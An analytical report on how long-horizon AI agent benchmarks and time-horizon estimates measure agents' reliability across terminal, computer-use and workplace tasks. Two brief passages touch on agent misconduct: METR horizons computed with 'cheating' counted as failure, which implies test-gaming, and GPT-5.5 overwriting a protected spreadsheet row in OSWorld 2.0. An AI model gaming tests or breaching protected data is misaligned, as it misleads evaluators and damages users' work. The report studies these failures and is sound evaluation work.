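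Chu and colleagues grouped TerminalWorld's Verified tasks by the number of commands in the reference solution and by the length of the original recording, then averaged the eight models' pass rates in each group. The averages ranged from 25.0% to 41.2% for tasks with more than 20 commands and reached 70.6% for tasks with 6 to 10 commands.

Recording length predicted success less well. Agents passed 51.0% of the tasks that had five commands or fewer but took over three minutes to record, presumably because much of that time was spent waiting for programs to finish. They passed only 25.0% of the tasks that had more than 20 commands but took under a minute. Chu and colleagues conclude that difficulty comes from the length of the plan an agent must carry out, not from how long it takes to run. That is plausible, but some groups are small because the 200 tasks are split so many ways, and the building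 and scripting tasks discussed earlier show that the type of work also matters.

#### LongCLI-Bench

Feng and colleagues started with 50 workflows from real research and engineering and 958 assignments from 108 computer-science courses. They had Codex attempt the tasks, then discarded those it did well and those they couldn't score consistently. The 20 remaining tasks ask an agent to build a program, add a feature, fix a bug or restructure existing code. The average project has more than 15,000 lines of code in 104 files.

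One set of tests checks the new requirements, another checks that existing features still work, and the agent has to pass both in full. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, passed an average of 16.7% of the tasks over three runs. Feng and colleagues also scored partial progress and found that most tasks stalled before they were 30% complete. Depending on the agent, 12% to 30% of runs broke something that had worked.

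These scores are low partly because Feng and colleagues deliberately kept tasks that an agent had failed. They published in February 2026, so current models would probably do better.

#### Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes 46 tasks in nine categories, including reproducing experiments, scientific computing, software engineering and games. In many of them, the agent has to repair a complete but deliberately broken project. The agent can run some simple checks, but most of the credit comes from hidden tests with harder inputs, such as renamed fields, missing values or rotated images.

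Each task has several graded subtasks. The score is their weighted average:

```
R = (w1 × r1 + w2 × r2 + ... ) / (w1 + w2 + ... )
```

Here *r* is the score on a subtask, from 0 to 1, and *w* is its weight. If four equally weighted subtasks score 1, 1, 0.8 and 0, the task scores 0.70. Li and colleagues count a task as solved at 0.95 or above.

Li and colleagues ran 17 models once on each of 46 tasks, all but one under Terminus 2, with a limit of 90 minutes. The average run took 239 turns, 9.8 million tokens and 88.9 minutes, and cost about $10.80. Grok 4.5 came first with 28.3%, or 13 tasks, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 with 15.2% each. The average model scored 6.4%. When only perfect scores counted, Grok 4.5 fell to 19.6%, the average fell to 3.2%, and ten models solved no tasks.

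Partial scores show how much the failures varied. Of the 782 runs, 50 solved the task, 90 came close with scores between 0.75 and 0.95, and 241 scored below 0.05. All-or-nothing scoring would give both of the last two groups a score of zero.

Most of the failed runs ended because time ran out. Li and colleagues classified the endings of 660 failed runs, and in 518 of them the agent was still working at the time limit. Few of these agents were about to finish, as the average score of a model's timed-out runs was between 0.10 and 0.35. Li and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is completing long work, not getting individual steps right. Their data don't quite establish this. An agent that spends an hour stuck on one obstacle also runs out of time, and so does a slow agent that would have succeeded in three hours. (The runs of one model, Hy3, averaged 176 minutes, so the limit may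 not have worked the same way for every model.)

Li and colleagues also made the benchmark difficult on purpose, repeatedly running DeepSeek V4 Pro on candidate tasks and adjusting the tasks until they were challenging. They don't report how long the tasks take people or include shorter versions of the same tasks, so their results show that agents struggle with this kind of work but not how much length contributes.

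### Independent errors at each step

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, mistakes are independent, and any mistake ruins the task. The chance of finishing is then the product of the chances at each step:

```
10 steps:    0.99^10  = 90%
100 steps:   0.99^100 = 37%
300 steps:   0.99^300 = 5%
```

In this model, small improvements in reliability greatly increase the length of task an agent can complete. At 99% reliability per step, the agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9% that rises to 693. A developer might not expect a gain of less than one percentage point in single-step accuracy to let the agent handle tasks ten times as long.

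The assumptions are strict, though. Real agents often notice and correct mistakes, and many mistakes don't matter. A mistyped command usually takes one more turn to fix. Bin and colleagues found that almost none of the failures in their runs matched simple patterns such as bad syntax, a missing program or a wrong path. The relevant "steps" are probably larger decisions, such as choosing a method or interpreting a requirement, which are hard to count.

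#### Ord's constant-risk model

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, avoided counting steps by using human time instead. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, he proposed that an agent faces the same risk of failure in every minute that a person would need for the task. Its success then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance, and its 50% horizon, *t50*, is its half-life:

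```
p = 2^(−t / t50)
```

Dividing a task into parts doesn't change the overall risk of failure. A 60-minute task carries the same risk as six 10-minute tasks in a row, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. This is why an agent with a time horizon of one day can't simply do a day's work twice. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 50% chance of completing Tuesday's, it has only a 25% chance of completing both.

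For GPT-5's original horizon of 137 minutes, the model predicts:

```
success at 8 hours = 2^(−480 / 137) = 9%
80% horizon        = 137 × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 44 minutes
```

METR's logistic curve gives a 27% success rate at eight hours and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, so GPT-5 seems to do worse than constant risk predicts on short tasks and better on long ones. This is weak evidence against Ord's model, because METR's 95% interval for the 80% horizon, 8 to 65 minutes, includes the 44 minutes that constant risk predicts. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's original data and got a steeper curve for GPT-5. On that curve, the 80% horizon would be about 29% of the 50% horizon, close to the 32% that constant risk predicts.

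Constant risk can also produce the early failures that Feng and colleagues observed. An agent that completes 10% of its tasks under constant risk would fail before the 30% mark in about half of its attempts (1 − 0.1^0.3 = 0.50). So early failures don't show that the beginning of a task is especially hard.

#### Risk that seems to fall

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant-risk model. A new analysis of METR's data had added a parameter, *k*, that lets the risk change during a task:

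```
p = 2^(−(t / t50)^k)
```

The risk is constant if *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates for AI models were all below 1 and clustered around 0.6. The estimate for people was about 0.37. If the risk really falls, an agent that gets through the first hour of a task without failing is less likely to fail in the second hour than it was in the first.

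With a *k* of 0.6 and GPT-5's horizon, the three formulas compare like this:

| | Constant risk | Falling risk | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 15 minutes | 93% | 83% | 86% |
| Success at 8 hours | 9% | 23% | 27% |
| Success at 40 hours | 0.0005% | 2% | 9% |
| 99% horizon | 2 minutes | 7 seconds | 28 seconds |

The falling-risk and logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well. They nearly agree in the middle of the range but differ by a factor of four in the bottom two rows, where there is little data. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

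### Differences between tasks

A falling curve of this kind doesn't show that the risk falls within a task, because averaging tasks with different risks per minute makes the risk appear to fall even when it is constant in each one. Ord had noted this problem in a footnote to the first paper.

Suppose half of all tasks at every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes:

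| Human time | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 25% | 59% |
| 2 hours | 87% | 6% | 47% |
| 4 hours | 76% | 0.4% | 38% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 0% | 29% |

Average success falls from 59% at one hour to 47% at two hours. Squaring the one-hour average to account for the doubled length would give only 35%. The actual figure is higher because the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks by two hours and most of its remaining successes are on easy ones, not because it becomes more reliable as it goes on.

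Zhao proves a general version of this. If an agent's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, its logistic curve is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. At exactly a quarter, the risk can only stay constant or rise. More data of the same kind wouldn't settle which pattern is right, because the curve records only whether the agent finished. Ord may therefore have changed his mind too soon.

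#### What repeated runs show

Running the same task several times helps separate random failures from differences in difficulty between tasks. If tasks of equal length were equally hard and failures were random, an agent would pass most tasks near its horizon on some attempts and fail them on others. With a 50% chance of success on each of six attempts, it would get the same result all six times on only about 3% of tasks.

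METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate at this length therefore mostly reflects which tasks the agent attempted.

Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models and METR's 228 tasks. When a model ran a task repeatedly, its runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If runs were independent and success depended only on the model and how long the task takes a human, this would have happened in about 60% of cases. The 60% is already high because many tasks are far too easy or too hard for a given model.

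Agreement between runs shows that tasks differ, but it doesn't explain why. An agent could fail every attempt because it lacks one piece of knowledge, because the tests are faulty, or because the task has many risky steps. If a task required ten correct decisions and the agent had a 60% chance of getting each one right, it would succeed only 0.6% of the time, even though it was able to make each decision correctly.

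Partial scores can help show why agents fail. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, seven models stopped work on the same legal task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87, each with about 20 minutes left. Independent random errors would rarely leave seven models with such similar scores. The models probably all missed the same requirement, or a hidden test checked something the instruction didn't make clear.

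#### Weighing the two explanations

A calculation from METR's data, which Zhao cites, gives a rough idea of how much each explanation contributes. It compares the ordinary 50% horizon with the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row.

If the risk of failure per minute is constant within each task, an agent is as likely to succeed four times on a one-hour task as once on a four-hour task. The four-run horizon should then be a quarter of the single-run horizon. This holds even if some tasks are riskier than others, provided that long tasks aren't riskier per minute than short ones. If instead the agent always passes some tasks and always fails the rest, all four runs of a task will have the same result, and the two horizons should be equal.

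The four-run horizon was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter on average, between the two predictions. Repeated attempts at a task agree more often than they would under constant risk, but less often than they would if each task were simply possible or impossible. Some of the agreement could come from something else, such as a server problem affecting several runs at once. Zhao looked for extra agreement between runs launched together and found no clear sign of it, but the test would often have missed a modest effect.

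Taken at face value, the result means either that the risk rises as an agent works through a task or that longer tasks are riskier from the start. Zhao's own analysis of the repeated runs also points this way for most of the strongest models. The evidence is weaker when the analysis includes only tasks with measured human times, and the result is then unclear for all ten of the strongest models in METR's newer collection.

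### When the same steps become harder

Each METR task has only one length, so the tasks can't be used to determine whether longer tasks carry a higher risk of failure from the start. Researchers can test this by giving a model work it knows how to do and varying only the amount. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports this kind of experiment with a synthetic task. Li and colleagues cite it as evidence that errors can accumulate over a long run even when a model does well on short ones.

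In Zhao's experiment, the model starts with a number and repeatedly multiplies it by a number from one list and adds a number from another. Every result is a single digit, so no step is difficult. The 24-step version is identical to the first 24 steps of the 48-step version, so any difference in the model's performance on those steps must come from how the task continues or how the prompt presents the task.

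The model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 such chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs (697 of 800) when the task ended there, but got the same first 24 steps right in only 72% (573 of 800) when the task went on to 48 steps. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps of a 96-step chain than on a 48-step chain.

Most of the drop for Qwen3-8B, and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b, came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists added only 144 tokens, far fewer than the amounts usually linked to problems with long texts. Zhao couldn't tell whether the model had more trouble finding the right number or went wrong because its reasoning got longer.

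In one of Zhao's experiments with Qwen3-8B, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended there and 13.4% when it continued. But when Zhao gave the model the correct result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate returned to about the level of the short task.

These are small models doing arithmetic without tools, and a terminal agent could avoid the problem by writing a short program. Still, the result undermines the assumption in Ord's models that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. If long terminal tasks also begin with more files to read and more requirements to remember, agents may be at a disadvantage from the start.

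### Recovering from mistakes

Ord suggested that if the risk of failure is roughly constant throughout a task, agents must be poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seem to recover better. They succeeded on about 50% of METR's tasks at 1.5 hours and more than 20% at 12 hours, where constant risk would predict about 0.4%. However, METR's data combine people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern even if people recover no better than agents.

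More direct evidence comes from how often agents make a final check. Bin and colleagues detected one in 29.5% of Terminal-Bench runs, 23.8% of LongCLI-Bench runs, and 66.2% of runs on BashArena, another terminal benchmark. The rate therefore depends on the task as well as the agent.

In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, agents stopped on their own in 124 failed runs. In 14 of these, the agent scored at least 0.75, so it had done most of the work but stopped without finding the remaining faults. Others stopped much earlier. Kimi K2.6's average score when it stopped on its own was only 0.11.

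When Feng and colleagues let agents on LongCLI-Bench see the test results and try again, scores improved only slightly. Giving agents a plan written by a person, or guidance during the work, helped much more. This suggests that many failures began with a poor plan, which an agent can't easily repair by fixing one failed test at a time. But people's plans may also have contained knowledge that the agents lacked, so the experiment doesn't isolate planning ability.

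### Retries, checkpoints and splitting the work

Retrying a whole task works best when failures are random. If an agent has a 50% chance on every task, it will solve 87.5% of them at least once in three attempts. If it instead always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third and solves the rest half the time, roughly as GPT-5 does near its horizon, three attempts will solve only 62.5%, and more attempts can't raise that above 67%.

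The first few attempts are therefore the most informative. When an agent fails three times in the same place, a fourth attempt is probably a waste of money. It would be better to change the model, supply the missing information or have a person do that part.

A checkpoint is a point at which someone, or a program, confirms that the work so far is correct and saves it. With 100 independent steps at 99% reliability, one attempt succeeds 37% of the time and two full attempts give a 60% chance of at least one success. If the agent instead works in ten sections of ten steps, with a check after each and one retry where needed, the chance rises to 91%:

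```
one section, first attempt:      0.99^10 = 0.904
one section, with one retry:     1 − (1 − 0.904)^2 = 0.991
all ten sections:                0.991^10 = 0.91
```

This also takes much less work than two full attempts, because the agent repeats only the sections that failed. The calculation assumes that the check catches every mistake, but an agent's own check may miss some.

Checkpoints show where an agent gets stuck, though they can't supply an ability it lacks. A team that knows its agent always fails to configure the network can assign that step to an engineer and leave the rest to the agent.

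Splitting a task into separate sessions may also help if length itself makes steps harder. In Zhao's experiment, starting fresh from a correct intermediate result reduced errors in the second half without any retries. Real work is often harder to divide. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A new session would need a good record of those attempts, and writing that record could introduce errors.

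An evaluator can make small changes to a benchmark to find out which of these measures is likely to help. Zhao recommends recording whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints and running some tasks at two lengths with the same beginning. For a server migration, one version could end once the database is working on the new machine, while the other continues until the website is live. If agents get the database working less often in the longer version, splitting the job may help. If they get it working equally often in both versions but always fail to bring the website up, the evaluator should examine that step first.

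## Time horizons for computer use and other work

METR's time horizons describe software tasks that an agent can do by typing commands. A lot of office work takes place in graphical programs instead and requires computer use, which means reading the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. METR has also estimated time horizons for computer use and several other kinds of work. Horizons for computer use have been much shorter than those for software, and in some domains task length predicts success so weakly that a horizon means very little.

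### One job done two ways

In the log task, an agent with a terminal can count the errors in seven files with a five-line loop. An agent with only a desktop and a graphical text editor needs about 40 actions to do the task. It has to open the folder, double-click the first file, open the search box, type "error", read the number of matches, close the file, and repeat this for the other six. Then it has to type the seven counts into a new document and save it under the right name in the right folder.

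Many of these actions can go wrong. The agent has to work out from a screenshot exactly where to click, and it may misread a small "15" as "16". A typed command avoids both problems.

The screen can also change while the agent is thinking. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks, includes a hotel booking page with a moving pop-up. Agents saw the close button but clicked where it had been. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) tests this problem with five tasks, such as reading a notification before it disappears. Each agent first has to pass with the screen paused, so a later failure is probably due to timing.

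Working through the screen is sometimes better than running commands. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes a scaffold whose agent uses code when the result belongs in a file and the screen when the result must be in an open application. In a purchase-order task in *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 relied more on the program's interface and kept the spreadsheet intact, but missed one of the approvals.

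### METR's comparison across domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), published in July 2025, mostly reused other groups' benchmark scores. METR also needed to know how long the tasks take people, and the quality of this information varied a lot. These were the main sources:

| Benchmark | Type of work | Source of task lengths |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own tasks | Software and research | Mostly timed human attempts |
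| SWE-bench Verified | Software issues | Annotators' estimates |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming puzzles | One METR researcher's typical times for similar puzzles |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | The same researcher's times on 28 problems |
| Mock AIME | Harder competition mathematics | Estimates based on the exam's time limit |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | Average of two experts' times |
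| OSWorld | Desktop computer use | Length of human demonstrations |
| WebArena | Website use | Recordings of people doing the tasks |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |
| Tesla FSD | Self-driving | Distance travelled, at assumed speeds |

METR fitted the same kind of curve it uses for software, with an allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Fitting the curve requires success rates for individual tasks, or at least for groups of easy and hard tasks. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld and WebArena, and a single score can't determine both the horizon and the slope. METR therefore assumed the average slope from its own tasks, about 0.6 per doubling of task length, and calculated the horizon that would produce each score.

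METR also adjusted OSWorld's times because people had completed only 72.36% of the tasks. It divided each time by 0.7236, which gives the expected total time if people try one after another until someone succeeds. A two-minute task then counts as 2 minutes 46 seconds. METR didn't make this adjustment for its own tasks, so computer-use horizons look slightly longer by comparison.

Software, science and mathematics had time horizons of 50 to over 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Computer-use horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind. This fits the other figures, since a 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, which would take about 23 months at four months each. Growth rates varied more in other domains, from doubling about every three months on Mock AIME to about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving.

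Poor tools may be one reason the computer-use horizons were short. OSWorld reported inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of 550 failed runs. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where agents could read a page's underlying structure as text, so inaccurate clicks were probably not the only problem.

### Computer use in 2026

These horizons are now out of date, and OSWorld has become too easy to provide new ones. In August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces official results for a later version of the benchmark, listed Claude Fable 5, using only the screen, at 86.0% and the top system at 90.2%. Half of the original OSWorld tasks take people less than two minutes, so these scores can't show how agents would do on a task that takes an hour.

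Newer benchmarks have longer tasks. *OS-Omni* (2026) covers five operating systems, and its tasks take people about 200 seconds on average. It again shows why an evaluator should measure time rather than count steps. Android tasks needed the fewest steps (46) but took 207 seconds, while macOS tasks needed the most (89) but took only 165 seconds.

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks with a median human time of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading a policy, finding receipts in email, checking bank records and responding to a message that arrives partway through. Each task has about 27 scored checks on average. The strict score counts only tasks that pass every check, while the partial score gives credit for each check passed. Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, listed these scores in late November 2026:

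| Model | Strict score | Partial score | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's makers |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | The benchmark's makers |

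The rows use different releases of the benchmark and different graders, so small differences between their scores mean little. On a subset of the tasks, OpenAI reports partial scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at about 75 minutes. These times are the agent's time in a simulation.

The newest models have been tested on Agents' Last Exam, where GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 47.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 46.9%, according to Snorkel AI. But graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of the benchmark's public tasks, so these scores are weaker evidence about computer use.

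#### A rough horizon for computer use

Nobody seems to have published a time horizon for computer use in 2026. METR's assumed-slope method can give a rough one from a strict score. For GPT-5.6 Sol, if we treat every task as taking the median 96 minutes:

```
log(0.273 / 0.727) = −0.98
log2(96 / t50) = 0.98 / 0.6 = 1.63
t50 = 96 / 2^1.63 = 31 minutes
```

When METR counted cheating as failure, the same model's software horizon was 11.3 hours, about 22 times longer than the 31 minutes for computer use. The 31 minutes is also close to what METR's 2025 trend would predict. A computer-use horizon of about two minutes in March 2025, doubling every four months, would reach about half an hour by the summer of 2026. The same calculation gives Claude Fable 5.1 a horizon of about 65 minutes, though on modified tasks.

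However, these estimates depend heavily on the assumed slope. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon would be 10 minutes with a slope of 0.3 and 49 minutes with a slope of 1. The agreement with METR's trend could therefore be a coincidence, and it's too early to say that the gap between computer use and software has narrowed.

Results by task length also suggest that METR's usual curve fits poorly here. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people under 45 minutes. The rough method gives Claude Opus 4.7 a horizon of 12 to 17 minutes, depending on its setup, which implies a success rate of 31% to 38% on half-hour tasks. Its real horizon was probably shorter. None of the models in this analysis completed a task that takes people more than 163 minutes.

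*OSWorld 2.0* also compares how long tasks take humans with the average partial score across five models, and counts a task as hard for agents if that average is below 0.3. Of the tasks under 30 minutes, 44% were hard, compared with 57% of those between 30 minutes and two hours and 76% of longer ones. Length matters, but many short tasks are hard for other reasons, such as a moving pop-up or a video the agent has to check. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that time-horizon trends from software transfer only partly to computer use. This seems right, though fewer than a third of the tasks take under an hour, so the evidence on short tasks is limited.

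#### Agents that avoid the screen

A computer-use score may reflect how well an agent uses code and the terminal as well as how well it uses a screen. In the OSWorld 2.0 runs, agents observed the computer through screenshots, yet about a quarter of their actions were terminal commands. GPT-5.5 did 78% of its work through code, files or programming interfaces. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives its agent direct shell access alongside the mouse and keyboard, whereas the main official baselines typically use only the screen.

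This is sensible for users who only want the job done. But if scores rise because agents find more ways to avoid using the screen, the agents may be no better at jobs that require it. A report should state which tools the agent had and how often it used them.

### Full-screen terminal programs

Some programs run in a terminal but fill the window with menus, tables and panels that the user operates with the keyboard. TerminalWorld doesn't include these programs. In *Beyond Task Completion* (October 2026), Hu, Wang and colleagues compared people and agents on 84 tasks in 15 of them. One task is to list a database's users and their access rules, and another involves adding a line to a card.

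Six experienced terminal users made one first attempt at each task, and each agent made three attempts. The agents saw the same program, either as text or as an image, and could only type, press keys, wait or submit. They couldn't run commands or read files outside the program. An automatic check determined whether each attempt succeeded.

| Who did the tasks | Screen input | Success rate | Average keystrokes |
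|---|---|---|---|
| Six people | Normal display | 76.4% | 43 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Plain text | 82.9% | 34 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Plain text | 83.3% | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Text with colours marked | 84.1% | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Text with colours marked | 84.1% | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision | Image | 68.3% | 34 |

The image version did worse, but it also used a different model, so the image may not be the cause. People took 57 seconds on a typical task (the median of the six times on each task, averaged over all tasks). Individual averages ranged from 32 to 206 seconds, and the fastest person also succeeded more often than most. These times include failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its human times.

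People and agents often succeeded on different tasks. The rank correlation between the human success rate and DeepSeek V4 Pro's was 0.35, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.57. Human and agent effort were more closely correlated. The agent tended to use more reasoning tokens on tasks that took people longer (0.62) and more keystrokes on tasks that needed more human keystrokes (0.77).

Hu and colleagues don't report whether agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so their published figures aren't enough to calculate a time horizon. Even if they did, their tasks would probably be too short and easy to show the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%.

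The results are still encouraging, because the researchers chose programs created in 2026, which the models were less likely to have seen in training. But the researchers also required that a user be able to discover each program's essential functions from the screen. The editor vim might not have met this condition, so these agents might do worse on the sessions that TerminalWorld excluded.

### When length predicts little

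A time horizon makes sense only if agents succeed less often on longer tasks. For questions about videos, METR found that success rates barely fall as the videos get longer. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If this trend continued, its accuracy would fall to 50% only on videos of over 1,000 minutes, but nobody had tested it at that length.

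Video length is a poor measure of how long a person needs to answer a question about the video, because they can skip to the relevant part. METR therefore also tested GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, a benchmark that records how much of each video is needed to answer the question. Success fell by less than one percentage point with each doubling of this amount, and the true effect could be zero. METR suspects that a question about a long video often needs no more steps than one about a short video.

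Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found a similarly weak relationship in ordinary jobs. They took 6,648 tasks from a US government database of occupations and had 41 language models write answers to examples of them. Workers with relevant experience reported how long each task takes and rated the answers from 1 to 9. They gave 60% of the answers a 7 or higher, which meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

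A task ten times as long lowered the log odds of success by only 0.27, which is about 6.6 percentage points at a success rate of 60%. When Mertens and colleagues analysed METR's software data, the drop was 1.08. Per doubling of length, these slopes are about 0.08 and 0.33. (METR's usual slope of 0.6 is steeper because it describes individual models, and combining strong and weak models flattens the curve.)

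With such a flat curve, the 50% horizon depends heavily on small changes. On the published curves for all the models combined, it is about 100 hours for answers that are just acceptable, but only 2.6 hours for answers as good as an average worker's. Growth rates are just as sensitive. Suppose a model's success rate rises from 60% to 70% at every task length:

```
change in log odds:            0.847 − 0.405 = 0.442
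flat curve (0.27 per tenfold): 10^(0.442 / 0.27) = 43 times the horizon
METR's slope (0.6 per doubling): 2^(0.442 / 0.6) = 1.7 times the horizon
```

Mertens and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 2.7 months, while the failure rate took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. These rates can differ so much because the curve of success rate against task length is nearly flat, so even a tiny improvement can produce a very short doubling time. For this reason, they prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

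They suggest that their curve is flatter than METR's because METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers. Errors in the workers' time estimates probably aren't the main cause, since the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5. The slope for computing and mathematical jobs was 0.29, so subject matter doesn't explain much of the difference either.

The format of the tasks may matter more. Each prompt contained all the necessary information, and the model had to answer in at most 700 words without opening files or using software. The computing and mathematical tasks take people 20 hours on average, but they might spend much of that time on work that this format leaves out. A worker reading a short answer may also miss a mistake that a test suite would catch. The study is therefore weak evidence that agents could do these long jobs from start to finish.

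### A test to run before fitting a horizon

An evaluator working in a new domain can make four checks with a spreadsheet:

1. **The lengths are human working times.** Video length, price and number of steps are poor substitutes.
2. **Success falls with length.** METR excludes a benchmark if the slope is below 0.25 per doubling for more than half of the models. At that slope, an agent that passes 50% of one-hour tasks would pass 38% of four-hour tasks and 27% of 16-hour tasks. A smaller fall than this is a warning.
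3. **The fall also appears within each type of task.** If all the long tasks involve video editing and all the short ones involve email, the type of work could explain the difference.
4. **The success rate crosses 50% within the lengths tested.** Otherwise the horizon is an extrapolation.

With only 25 tasks in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of 12 percentage points in the second check, so it's better to compare groups whose task lengths differ by a factor of 16 or more. If several models have attempted the tasks, Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting each task's estimated difficulty for AI against its human time. Human time is a poor guide to that difficulty wherever the points scatter widely or the trend is flat.

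OSWorld 2.0 seems to pass the second check, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 failed the fourth because they completed fewer than half of even the shortest tasks. Adding tasks of 2 to 30 minutes would help. Where task length only weakly predicts success, an evaluator should report success rates by task type instead. METR also suggests measuring how fast the agent works or how much it raises people's productivity.

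### Which comparisons between domains are sound

Errors in the human times matter least when comparing two models on the same tasks, or when comparing growth rates between domains that both pass the test. Comparing growth rates is a mistake if either domain's curve is nearly flat.

Comparing the horizons themselves is much less precise. METR's mathematics times came from one researcher, its AIME times assume a contestant in roughly the top 250 in the United States, and its OSWorld times came from demonstrations. Differences like these could easily explain a factor of two between domains, but are much less likely to explain a factor of 50. Both horizons should also be based on strict success, since a partial score of 60% doesn't mean an agent completes 60% of tasks.

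An agent's time horizon on software tasks doesn't predict how it will do at other work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. An evaluator can measure how much of the difference comes from using a graphical interface by giving the same agent the same jobs in a terminal and through a graphical interface, as in the log example, and comparing the success rates.

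## How benchmark horizons compare with success in actual use

METR measures time horizons on self-contained tasks with clear instructions, automatic scoring and no human help. People usually give agents vaguer work and can step in when it goes wrong. OpenAI's figures for its own researchers allow a rough comparison. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help, although METR had put GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours in June. Agents are probably worse at everyday work than at benchmark tasks, but some of this gap arises because the two figures measure different things.

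### OpenAI's figures for its researchers

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finished researchers' tasks without human intervention. These are the results as reported by The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026):

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

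OpenAI described its approach in the September edition of *Research acceleration* (2026). It used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that examines session records, to judge whether each task succeeded. It grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. OpenAI's term "researcher" covers everyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

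The September analysis also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could skew its success rate considerably. Suppose 100 sessions include 32 successes, 38 failures and 30 that the classifier can't label. The reported success rate is 32 out of 70, or 46%. The true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%, depending on how many of the unlabeled sessions succeeded. A report of this kind should therefore state how many sessions it excluded.

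Success also varied greatly with the type of work. OpenAI estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code (the software that runs a finished model for its users), according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). These rates differ by 54 percentage points, while those for the two length bands differ by only 11. The type of work is therefore more useful than its length for deciding whether to delegate a particular job.

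In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the table, because an agent can complete some tasks that take days and still fail most of those that take an afternoon.

### A rough horizon from usage

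The two bands are one doubling apart, so they are just enough to draw METR's kind of curve. Taking the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), the October figures give:

```
log odds at 2.8 hours: log(0.46 / 0.54) = −0.16
log odds at 5.7 hours: log(0.35 / 0.65) = −0.62
slope b = 0.46 per doubling
t50 = 2.8 hours × 2^(−0.16 / 0.46) = 2.2 hours
t80 = 2.2 hours × 2^(−1.386 / 0.46) = 16 minutes
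```

The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. October's 50% horizon is just inside the range of task lengths in the table. The other three horizons are below that range, and the two 80% horizons are far below it. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, its 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16.

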